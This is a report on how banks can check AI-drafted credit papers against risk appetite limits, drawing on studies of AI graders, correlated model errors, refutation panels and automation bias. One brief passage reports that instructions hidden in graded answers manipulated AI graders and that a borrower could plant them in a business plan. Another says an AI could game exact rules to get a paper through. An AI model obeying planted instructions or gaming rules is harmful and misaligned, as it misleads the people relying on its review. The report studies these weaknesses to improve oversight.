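Suppose transport was £252m, or 4.2%, when the board said it wanted less low-margin transport lending. The bank has since added three low-margin transport loans of £10m each. All three credit papers correctly showed that transport was within its limit. Together, the loans raised transport's share by half a percentage point against the board's wishes, although nobody had proposed raising it.

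The bank can also breach a limit when two papers are in progress at once. If another team proposes a £12m loan to a coach company, both papers will start from 4.7% and show 4.9%. If the bank makes both loans, transport lending will reach £306m, or 5.1%. Each paper's arithmetic is correct, so rechecking it would not reveal the breach.

Sector labels can hide a third kind of drift. The Financial Stability Board tells institutions to consider how risks interact across business lines. A fall in demand for haulage would also hurt lorry dealers, whom the bank may class as retail, and warehouse owners, whom it may class as property. By lending more to these borrowers, the bank could increase its exposure to haulage while its transport share stayed the same.

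Reviewers of individual papers cannot correct this by being more careful, because they don't see the other papers. The bank needs someone to compare the whole portfolio with the risk appetite statement regularly, and it needs a running total of lending to the sector that includes loans awaiting approval. Each credit paper can then show the sector's share of the portfolio when the board adopted the statement, now, after this loan, and if all pending loans are approved.

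### Whether the haulier's loan fits the appetite statement

The reviewer first has to decide what "low-margin transport lending" means. It could mean loans on which the bank earns little, or loans to transport companies that earn little themselves. The haulier's audited earnings are £4.0m on revenue of £31m, a margin of about 13% before the cost of replacing lorries, so it is hard to say whether the company itself is low-margin. The loan is easier to classify. If it would pay 1.8 percentage points above the bank's cost of funds, and the bank's corporate loans pay 2.5 points above it on average, the loan would be low-margin.

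The purpose of the statement can settle which reading is right. The Financial Stability Board asks for qualitative statements that explain clearly why an institution takes on or avoids a type of risk. If the minutes of the bank's board show that it thought transport loans paid too little for their risk, the relevant margin is the bank's own, and the board wanted fewer loans like this one. If the minutes don't give a reason, the reviewer should ask the chief risk officer.

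Cutting the loan to £10.8m, the most the debt cap allows on earnings of £4.2m, would not solve this problem, because transport would still rise to about 4.9%, at the same low margin.

The board asked for less of this lending but did not ban it, so the committee may still approve the loan. It might do so because the haulier also keeps large deposits with the bank, or because £20m of other transport loans will be repaid by the summer. But the draft's sentence "transport exposure remains within the limit" would not tell the committee that it was making an exception. The reviewer could replace it with "The loan keeps transport within the 5% limit but adds to low-margin transport lending, which the board wants to reduce. Approval would be an exception and needs a recorded reason."

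### Writing more of the policy as exact rules

An obvious remedy for the trouble with "less" is for the bank to write more of its policy as exact rules. Reviewers would apply them more consistently, and breaches would be easy to see. Putting a policy into exact form can also expose its contradictions. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to help turn company manuals into 285 compliance tests for AI agents across six fields, and finds and repairs inconsistencies in the process.

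Exact rules help because a program outside the model can then block actions that break them, which is the kind of control that Panavas and colleagues recommend. Exact rules alone would not make an AI follow the policy. The handbook's rule was already exact, naming two people who could authorise a dismissal, and GPT-5.5 did not follow it.

The main objection to exact rules is that they encourage people to comply with the letter alone. Suppose the bank replaces its statement with "no transport loan may pay less than 2.0 points above the cost of funds". The relationship manager could raise the haulier's rate from 1.8 to 2.0 points and cut the arrangement fee to match, leaving the bank with the same income, or could classify the haulier as a "logistics services" company. Teams may also treat a limit as a target and look for £18m of transport loans because that much room is unused. An AI instructed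 to produce a paper that passes could find the same workarounds without anyone suggesting them.

An exact rule can also stop good loans. A very safe transport company might deserve a rate of 1.9 points, but the bank would have to turn it away.

Vague purposes have the opposite weakness, because a fluent writer can argue that almost any loan is "prudent". The bank can reduce both problems by using its exact rules and its stated purposes as separate checks. It would stop any loan that breaches a limit, however good the argument for it, until someone with the authority to raise the limit does so. A reviewer could still send a loan that passes every limit to the committee solely because it conflicts with a stated purpose. The 2.0-point rule would then stop the loan at 1.8 points, and a reviewer who noticed the smaller fee could still object to the loan at 2.0.

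## Using AI models as reviewers

Checking the haulier's paper properly could take longer than writing it, so a bank has good reason to give some of the checking to an AI reviewer, a language model instructed to find faults in a document or grade it. How well this works can depend more on the instruction and the evidence than on the choice of model.

### Four designs

The simplest design is an open request, such as "Find the faults in this credit paper." It takes seconds to write and can turn up problems that nobody thought to ask about. But it doesn't specify what counts as a fault, and the model tends to miss omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes.

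Grading by rubric means giving the model a written list of criteria. The model might answer "Does the paper state which definition of earnings it uses?" and thirty similar questions. The rubric is meant to make every reviewer apply the same standard and to show exactly where a draft falls short.

A refutation panel is meant to reduce false alarms. One model lists possible faults, and other models then receive each fault with the evidence and try to show that it isn't real. Only the faults they can't refute go to a person.

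In a debate, one model argues that the draft is sound, another argues that it is flawed, and a human or AI judge decides. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once the second model points it out, even if the judge would not have found it alone.

### How closely rubric graders match experts

Experts disagree about legal work, so an AI grader often has no single right mark to match. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a German study in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams. On a scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by 6.5 points on average.

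Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric does the most to bring an AI's marks close to those of human graders. On four American law-school finals, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 without it. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, rubrics raised the correlation between an AI judge and human experts from 0.204 to 0.627, still far below the 0.965 correlation between human graders and the lead expert. In medicine, Nagl cites a test with 34 criteria on which GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

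The strongest case for AI review comes from *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three AI models judged the same 4,052 yes-or-no items about AI-written financial reports. On average, two analysts gave the same answer 81.1% of the time, while a model and an analyst did so 84.8% of the time. The majority answers of the two groups matched on 90.4% of the items. On questions this specific, a model could replace an analyst about as well as another analyst could.

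But AI models had also written the questions, using the reports being compared, so a point that all the reports left out might never have become a question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a benchmark in which replacing AI-written criteria with expert ones made AI judges about 27% more accurate. But writing criteria takes experts a lot of time. In one Chinese legal benchmark that Nagl describes, each task and its rubric took about three hours of expert time.

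An AI reviewer can miss a fatal error even with a good rubric. In a Polish study, an AI reviewer had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examiners had scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A bank's rubric should therefore list the errors that fail a credit paper whatever its total score, such as a breach of the debt cap. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught the errors in the Polish judgments.

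An AI grader can also hide a legitimate disagreement. In a Thai study of bar-exam answers, three examiners interpreted the grading rules differently on points the rules did not cover. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible interpretation. A credit committee would want to know about such a disagreement, so an AI's verdict on whether the haulier's guarantees are reasonable could mislead the committee even if most officers agreed with it.

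Rubric graders can also be manipulated. Nagl cites tests in which people hid instructions to the grader inside the answer, and these attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. A borrower could hide similar instructions in a business plan.

Comparing documents sometimes works better than scoring them. In one experiment, practising attorneys judged answers that the researchers had written at three levels of quality. The attorneys' rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they scored them with a rubric. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs, at 0.38 against 0.20. Comparing pairs would help a bank choose between two AI systems, but it is less useful for reviewing a single draft, because the better of two credit papers can still be wrong.

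### When models make the same mistakes

A bank can use several AI models to check another model's output, but this works well only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

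More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the two sets of exam questions that Kim and colleagues analysed, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for other similarities. Choosing a reviewer from a different company than the drafting AI is therefore sensible, but it won't make the two independent.

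Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel on a task close to source checking. Nine models from seven families labelled pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The panel gave only about as much information as two independent judges. On 1,000 pairs, it matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set, the panel scored 77.7% and the best member 84.2%.

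All nine models agreed on 319 pairs in the first set, but they disagreed with the human majority on 29 of these. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong, so the models' unanimity was weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the 29 may not be real errors, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed.

Other studies also find that adding AI judges helps less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury clearly beat its best member on any of seven panels of test data. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that taking five votes from a small model instead of one raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

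The problem also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Disagreement among models can still be informative. In the experiment by Luan and colleagues, the analysts disagreed on 60% of the items on which the models disagreed, but on only 17% of the items on which the models all agreed. A panel of models is therefore more useful for choosing which claims a person should read than for deciding those claims by vote.

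### A census of three AI scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used a refutation panel to count errors in 565 clinical notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote on the same 142 consultations. The consultations were simulated or scripted, some with actors, and involved no real patients.

1. **Finding candidates.** Claude Opus 5 made twelve passes over every note, eleven for particular kinds of failure and one for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
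2. **Filtering.** The same model rated their importance, and 5,898 went forward for review.
3. **Refuting.** Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each received the full note and transcript, with an instruction to refute the candidate if that was at all defensible. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements.

The panel upheld 618 (10.5%) of the candidate errors it reviewed, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one upheld error. Some notes recorded a physical examination during a telephone call. One recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol, and another referred to a patient as a woman although he had given his name as John Smith.

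Several passes could find the same error, so the researchers' main estimate is that the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors. The scribes also had no patient records, which might have supplied names and sexes in a real clinic. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The search for errors and the panel's review cost about $530, less than a dollar a note. Few hospitals could afford to have clinicians read every note twelve times, so the low cost is an advantage of AI review, though nobody knows how many errors all twelve passes missed.

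#### What changing the instruction did

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes again, under a more lenient standard. Claude was instructed to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld, of 1,295 | Notes with at least one upheld |
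|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refute if defensible | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, refute if defensible | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Full panel, refute if defensible | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share upheld by nearly 70 percentage points. Using GPT-5.5 instead of Claude Opus 5 changed it by about 8 points, and using the full panel instead of Claude Opus 5 alone changed it by one point.

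The two instructions set different tests for what counts as an error, so none of these figures is the true error rate. Under the strict instruction, an error counts only if it is so clear that a determined sceptic cannot explain it away, while under the lenient one it counts if it is worth correcting. A hospital buying a scribe needs to know which test produced the vendor's error rate, as does a bank told that an AI reviewer "found no significant errors".

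Under the strict instruction, the panel was also more likely to uphold errors that a reviewer can confirm by looking at the text. It upheld 32.2% of candidate errors about a wrong dose or measured value and 24.6% of those about invented content. It upheld only 6.1% of omissions, 5.2% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, and 4.5% of cases in which a plan or possibility was presented as done or definite. In the re-reviewed sample, the share of wrong-heading complaints upheld rose from 4.3% under the strict instruction to 88.5% under the lenient one.

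A refutation panel would probably treat a credit paper in the same way. It would uphold the criticism that "the draft misstates revenue" but might reject "four guarantees are excessive", because someone can nearly always defend asking for more security. The bank should use such a panel for factual errors and send criticisms that depend on judgement straight to a person.

#### What the clinicians found

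Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. A physician who co-wrote the study agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. These results suggest that most of the 618 upheld findings were real, but the clinicians checked only 33 of them.

The clinicians also saw 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but did not uphold, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. This suggests that the clinicians' standard was closer to the lenient instruction than to the strict one. In total, they judged 45 of 46 items to be genuine, so the check cannot rule out that clinicians tend to agree with whatever error they are shown. Including some candidates known to be false would have tested this.

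### Fixed rules for known defects

Some checks that people give to an AI reviewer would be better left to a simple program. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, studied AI agents that change computer network settings. After a change, software collects readings from the network's routers into a dossier, and a verifier judges whether the dossier shows that the change worked.

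The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each, every one with a single visible defect: an out-of-date snapshot, a reading attributed to the wrong command, a reading that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw output. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged each dossier three times. Both accepted all 24 altered dossiers every time. A program with rules for these four defects rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones.

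The program did so well because the researchers had written its rules for the four kinds of defect they planted, and it had no rules for any others. The experiment also used two small models, so it does not show that a leading model would miss the same defects. Zhang and colleagues say a fair test of an AI verifier's value would use unfamiliar evidence that needs interpretation.

The experiment does support writing a rule for a defect once someone can define it exactly. A bank could have a program reject accounts more than a year old, or any figure labelled "audited" that comes from the management accounts. An AI reviewer could then look for problems that nobody has defined, and the bank could add a rule whenever the reviewer finds a new kind that a program could recognise.

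### Evidence that misleads the reviewer

An AI reviewer can reason correctly from the evidence it receives and still approve a false statement. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents dated to 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)". An agent could reasonably conclude that only 20 existed, and a verifier that compared the agent's answer with the tool's output would find them consistent.

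To test the effect of the wording, Jeffries wrote 30 false answers, each based on one of three faults in a tool's output: an undisclosed search limit, an undisclosed cut in the results, or an estimate presented as exact. Three AI verifiers then judged each answer twice. They accepted the false answers all 90 times when given the misleading output, and rejected them all 90 times when the output disclosed the missing information.

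Clearer wording did little to fix another fault, in which document numbers could be mistaken for scanned-page numbers. Verifiers accepted these false answers 18 times out of 30 with the original wording and 14 times with the clearer wording. Jeffries recommends that software enforce the distinction.

In another test, verifiers judged 46 false answers that agents had actually written. Jeffries varied the evidence the verifiers received and the question they had to answer.

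| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

Asking the verifiers whether the answer was correct made no useful difference when they lacked the facts. Giving them the facts but asking whether the answer was "supported" helped only partly, perhaps because a verifier could take this to mean supported by the tool's output alone. The verifiers rejected every false answer only when they had the facts and were asked whether the answer was correct.

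Jeffries built the cases from faults already known in one system, so the figures don't show how common such faults are. But the cause is ordinary and could also arise in a bank. A search of the haulier's files might return 20 of 200 letters with no sign that there were more. The AI could then write "the correspondence shows no disputes", and an AI reviewer working from the same 20 letters would approve it.

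### Critique and debate

An AI can also offer criticisms and let a person weigh them and decide. DeepFact's auditing rounds worked this way, and specialists' accuracy rose, although part of the gain may have come from the specialists looking again.

People reviewing AI outputs alone may miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while unaided clinicians found them in only 6.2%. If the extra errors are real, an AI reviewer could be very useful, but it is difficult to confirm that they are. When ten clinicians in a related study judged whether flagged errors were genuine, their agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect.

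A person may also accept a criticism simply because the AI raised it. Nagl cites evidence that graders tend to give marks closer to one they have already seen.

Debate is meant to reduce this risk by adding a defender. One model could argue that the haulier's restructuring costs are a normal expense because they have appeared three years in a row. The other could reply that the company has now finished closing depots. A credit officer would hear both arguments, and each model could point out where the other had misquoted the accounts.

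However, models often share errors, and if both models in a debate misunderstand the accounts in the same way, neither will point out the mistake. The experiment with AI advocates also suggested that a judge's verdict may depend on who argues the case. The judge should therefore have the source documents as well as the arguments. Neither DeepFact nor the scribe census tested debate, so its value for credit papers is still a plausible guess.

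### Working rules for a bank

**Narrow questions** make a model's answers easier to check. Asking "Is the £0.8m adjustment reasonable?" tends to produce a fluent essay, whereas a person can check the answer to "What restructuring costs did the company report in each of the last three years?" in a minute. The reviewer can then judge whether the costs are likely to recur.

**An AI reviewer should be given the evidence.** A study cited by Fox and colleagues found that an AI checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries. For the haulier, the evidence would include three years of accounts, the current lending policy, and a statement of how many files the search covered and how many it returned. The instruction should also allow the answer "the documents do not settle this", so the model does not have to guess.

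**The result should include the reviewer's instructions.** The credit committee should see which model reviewed the paper, what evidence it had and what standard it applied. A useful entry would read: "The AI reviewer had instructions to reject any criticism with a defensible answer. It upheld two of 19 criticisms, and all 19 are attached." The entry should include the rejected criticisms because the clinicians thought all 13 of the rejected candidate errors they saw were real.

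The bank can test the AI reviewer by planting errors in copies of old credit papers that its officers have checked, then seeing which errors the AI finds. One copy might present adjusted earnings as audited, and another might leave out a major customer's notice. The bank should also include the original papers, to see how often the AI flags a sound one.

The bank should repeat the test whenever the model or the instruction changes, because an upgrade can make a reviewer worse. In a German study that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 agreed more closely with human graders when it had the grading scheme and the sample solution, but GPT-5.1 agreed less closely when it had the same material. If the AI finds the wrong earnings figure but not the missing customer, the bank can still use it to check figures, but a person has to look for omissions.

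## Organising human review and sign-off

When a credit officer signs the haulier's paper, the committee assumes that a competent person has checked it and takes responsibility for it. The signature can't guarantee this, since an officer who had read only the first page could also sign.

The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, used AI to help prepare its framework for examining how banks use AI. It discloses this in a footnote and says that the content has been "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". The review may have been excellent, but a reader cannot tell who did it, what they checked or how long they had.

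A signature means what its readers think it means only if the reviewer meets five conditions:

| Condition | How the haulier's reviewer could fall short |
|---|---|
| Competence | Doesn't know that lenders look at several years of "one-off" costs |
| Time | Has half an hour for a paper that takes a day to check |
| Access to sources | Sees the latest accounts but not those of the two earlier years |
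| Independence from the drafter | Wrote the AI's instructions, or earns a bonus if the loan goes ahead |
| Power to refuse | Can comment, but the relationship manager decides whether to change anything |

When an AI writes the draft, it is easy to overlook whether the reviewer is independent. The officer who chose the files and wrote the instructions may feel like an outside reader but is partly the author. If that officer forgot to include earlier accounts, they are unlikely to notice that the accounts are missing when they check the result.

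### A law firm whose review failed

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn to apologise for errors in the motion. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that these included AI "hallucinations", such as invented citations, and that the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner had caught the mistakes. The list of errors ran to three pages, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

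Sullivan & Cromwell already had what its letter called "comprehensive policies and training requirements" (Legal IT Insider, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). Its lawyers did not follow the firm's protocols or properly review the citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The firm's standard review process also missed the errors before filing, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

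Sullivan & Cromwell was probably competent to catch the errors. The firm later reviewed all its filings in the case and found no other errors that it believed to be AI-related, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), so it could evidently check thoroughly once it knew there were errors to find. Reviewers may have missed them at first because an emergency motion left little time, or because a second reader assumed that the first had looked up the cases, but these are guesses.

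Opposing counsel found the errors because they had the skill and a strong motive to look for them. A credit paper has no equivalent reader. The borrower wants the loan and may never see the paper, and the relationship manager usually wants the loan too. A bank therefore has to give someone the job of looking for reasons to refuse the loan, and protect that person when they find one.

### Experiments on automation bias

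Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial to measure it in physicians. They recruited 44 in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations.

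Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*:

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
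|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, physicians got the main diagnosis right in about 62% of those cases, compared with about 90% for physicians given sound advice. On that assumption, most physicians resisted the wrong advice, but far too many were misled by it.

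The trial had no group without AI, so the gap has two possible causes. The wrong advice may have misled some physicians, which is automation bias. Others may have lacked the help that the right advice gave the first group. The trial shows that wrong advice produces worse diagnoses than right advice, but not whether it produces worse diagnoses than no advice.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Its age matters less than usual because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but any that remained might be harder to spot.

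*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI, using ChatGPT-5.1 and again planting errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

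The physicians presumably did better because the colours showed them where to look. But language models often make the same mistakes, so three raters could mark the first model's error green. A reviewer who has learned to trust the colours might then check that case less carefully than they would have without them.

#### Physicians editing AI drafts

Approving a finished text is a different task from diagnosing a patient, and Biro and colleagues (2025) came closer to it by asking 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the reply.

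Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. The planted errors included factual errors and omissions, and the range is so narrow that physicians must have caught the two kinds about equally often. AI reviewers, by contrast, were much worse at finding omissions in clinical notes. A physician may know from experience what a reply should contain and notice when part of it is missing. Reviewers of a credit paper could have less of this advantage, because the missing fact may be in one of many notes to a long set of accounts.

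Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word. For each error, at most nine of the 20 physicians sent the draft unchanged, but at least 13 left the error in, so at least four edited the draft and still missed the error. A bank therefore can't treat an edit history as evidence that somebody checked the facts, because the reviewer may only have improved the wording.

Meanwhile, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Reviewers' feeling of control over an AI tool is therefore a poor guide to whether they have it. The study did not have physicians write the same replies without drafts, so it cannot show whether they would have made fewer mistakes that way.

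### Who reads what, and in what order

A bank can change how reviewers work as well as who they are. None of the experiments above compared ways of organising a review, so the evidence for each is partly indirect.

#### Forming a view before reading the draft

A reviewer who first reads in the AI's draft that the haulier earns £4.8m may treat that figure as a starting point and ask only whether it is defensible. To avoid this, the reviewer can work from the accounts and write down a few conclusions before opening the draft. For the haulier, these might be earnings of £4.2m, a loan of at most £10.8m, and guarantees from the two owners. The reviewer would then immediately see that the AI had reached a different answer on all three.

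DeepFact's specialists worked in this order, but the experiment did not test whether the order helped. The method repeats some of the drafting work, and a reviewer who has committed to an answer may defend it when the draft has a better one. Limiting the first step to the few conclusions on which the decision depends reduces this repetition.

#### Adding a second reader

If two readers each find 30% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will find 51%. In practice, people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Each reader may also check less carefully because they know someone else is checking the same paper.

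A second check can still miss errors, as Sullivan & Cromwell's standard review did. A bank can make the check more useful by giving the second reader a different task. One person could check the draft against the sources while another, without seeing the draft or the first person's notes, lists what the paper should contain.

#### Using specialists

A lawyer is better placed than a credit analyst to notice that a guarantee is unenforceable, and an accountant is more likely to question the haulier's restructuring costs. There is modest evidence for dividing review by specialism. In a pilot for DeepFact, people checked claims less accurately when the claims were even slightly outside their own specialism.

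The danger is that nobody considers how the parts fit together. The loss of the customer appears in the accounts, but it also affects the debt cap, the reporting terms and the case for guarantees. If the accountant mentions it only in a note on revenue, the lawyer may never hear of it. One person therefore has to read the whole paper after the specialists have finished, and should sign it.

#### Scaling the review to the stakes

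No bank can afford to have four people read every overdraft application. The OCC's framework suggests matching the strength of the controls to the consequences of failure. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the factors examiners may consider, such as whether the bank can reverse a decision, how much customers could lose and how much the system can do without a person.

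The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall into the highest tier, "Critical", and AI-assisted underwriting into the next, "High". The OCC, however, gives "internal drafting assistance" as an example of a use that could carry relatively little risk.

An AI-written credit paper could fit either of the last two descriptions. A bank might call it drafting because people still make the decision, but if the committee relies on the paper without opening the accounts, the AI has influenced the loan as much as an underwriter would. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) advises banks to give particular attention to systems that "materially influence" credit decisions. The haulier's paper belongs in the higher tier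 by that test.

Loan size alone isn't enough to set the level of review. A small loan can have unusual terms, and many small loans can contain the same error if the same AI wrote their papers. A bank could give small loans a light review and also pick a few at random for a full one.

### What checking costs

AI drafting saves time only if preparing the files, then checking and correcting the draft, takes less time than writing and checking a paper without AI. Suppose an officer needs ten hours to write the haulier's paper and a colleague needs two to check it, for a total of 12. With AI, the bank might spend half an hour preparing the files, seven hours checking and two hours correcting, for a total of 9.5 hours and a saving of 2.5.

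If the reviewer finds the customer's notice and has to redo the earnings forecast and the loan terms, correcting the paper might take five hours instead of two. The total would be 12.5 hours, half an hour more than without AI.

Checking an AI's draft takes longer in this example because officers also learned about the borrower by writing the paper themselves. An officer who had copied the figures by hand would probably have read note 27 while doing so. When an AI copies them, the reviewer has to learn the file separately. Skipping that step would restore the time saved by using the AI, but nobody could tell from the paper that it had been skipped.

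Medicine has the best evidence on the burden of review, because hospitals already use AI to draft replies to patients. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per message, but warns that the mental effort of reviewing them may offset the gain. Some of the saving may come from clinicians who don't check the drafts, as many of the physicians in Biro's simulation evidently didn't.

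Drafts that nobody needs also take time to review. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system. The AI drafted a reply to every incoming message, although 80% of the messages never received one. Use of the drafts was only 19.4%, although better instructions to the AI had raised it from 12% to 20%.

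Across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and that measured time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt that the drafts lightened their work. Feeling less burdened is a real benefit, but the drafts may not shorten working hours for hospitals that expect them to.

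Checking an AI draft sometimes takes more time than the draft saves. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared drafts from six AI models with replies that clinicians had written. The drafts often introduced errors and unnecessary details and failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. Editing them could take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

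Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a warning from Sarah Preum, who worked on the study it describes, that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". The researchers found that adapting the AI to how each physician writes improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. A bank might get a similar benefit by giving the AI its officers' past papers, though this could also teach the AI their bad habits.

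*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes well the choice facing a busy clinician. If an AI draft differs a lot from what the clinician would have written, they can correct it and lose the efficiency that justified using AI, or leave it and send the patient a poor reply. A tired credit officer faces the same choice.

Reusing earlier checks could reduce the work of review. Liu and colleagues propose storing the reasoning behind an AI's answers as separate records that people can inspect and approve, so that later users can see who has verified what. They argue that this would make it practical to check reasoning that now takes too much work to verify. For the haulier, the bank could record why it accepted only £0.2m of the restructuring costs and start from there at next year's review. But the record would need an expiry date, because a judgement that was sound this year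 may be wrong after another round of redundancies.

### Duties on the people who sign

Lawyers have the clearest duties to check AI outputs. In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court considered two cases in which lawyers had relied on authorities that did not exist. In one, a solicitor had trusted legal research done by his client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. This duty also applies when someone else used the AI, just as a lawyer remains responsible for a trainee's work.

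The court also said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical and effective measures to ensure that lawyers meet these duties, and warned that guidance alone was not enough. Sullivan & Cromwell's policies illustrate the problem, although the English ruling did not bind its New York lawyers.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence and honesty towards courts, to generative AI. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent checking an AI's draft, but not for the hours the AI saved. The opinion is advice on the association's model rules, and each state sets its own binding rules.

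For American banks, the main idea is "effective challenge", which comes from 2011 guidance on quantitative models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 but kept the idea. Effective challenge requires reviewers with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. The new guidance also states that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

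This guidance doesn't cover the AI that drafted the haulier's paper, because it explicitly excludes generative AI and is about methods that produce numerical estimates. It also doesn't create enforceable standards for the models it does cover. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI. Effective challenge still describes well what a bank should want from a person who signs a credit paper.

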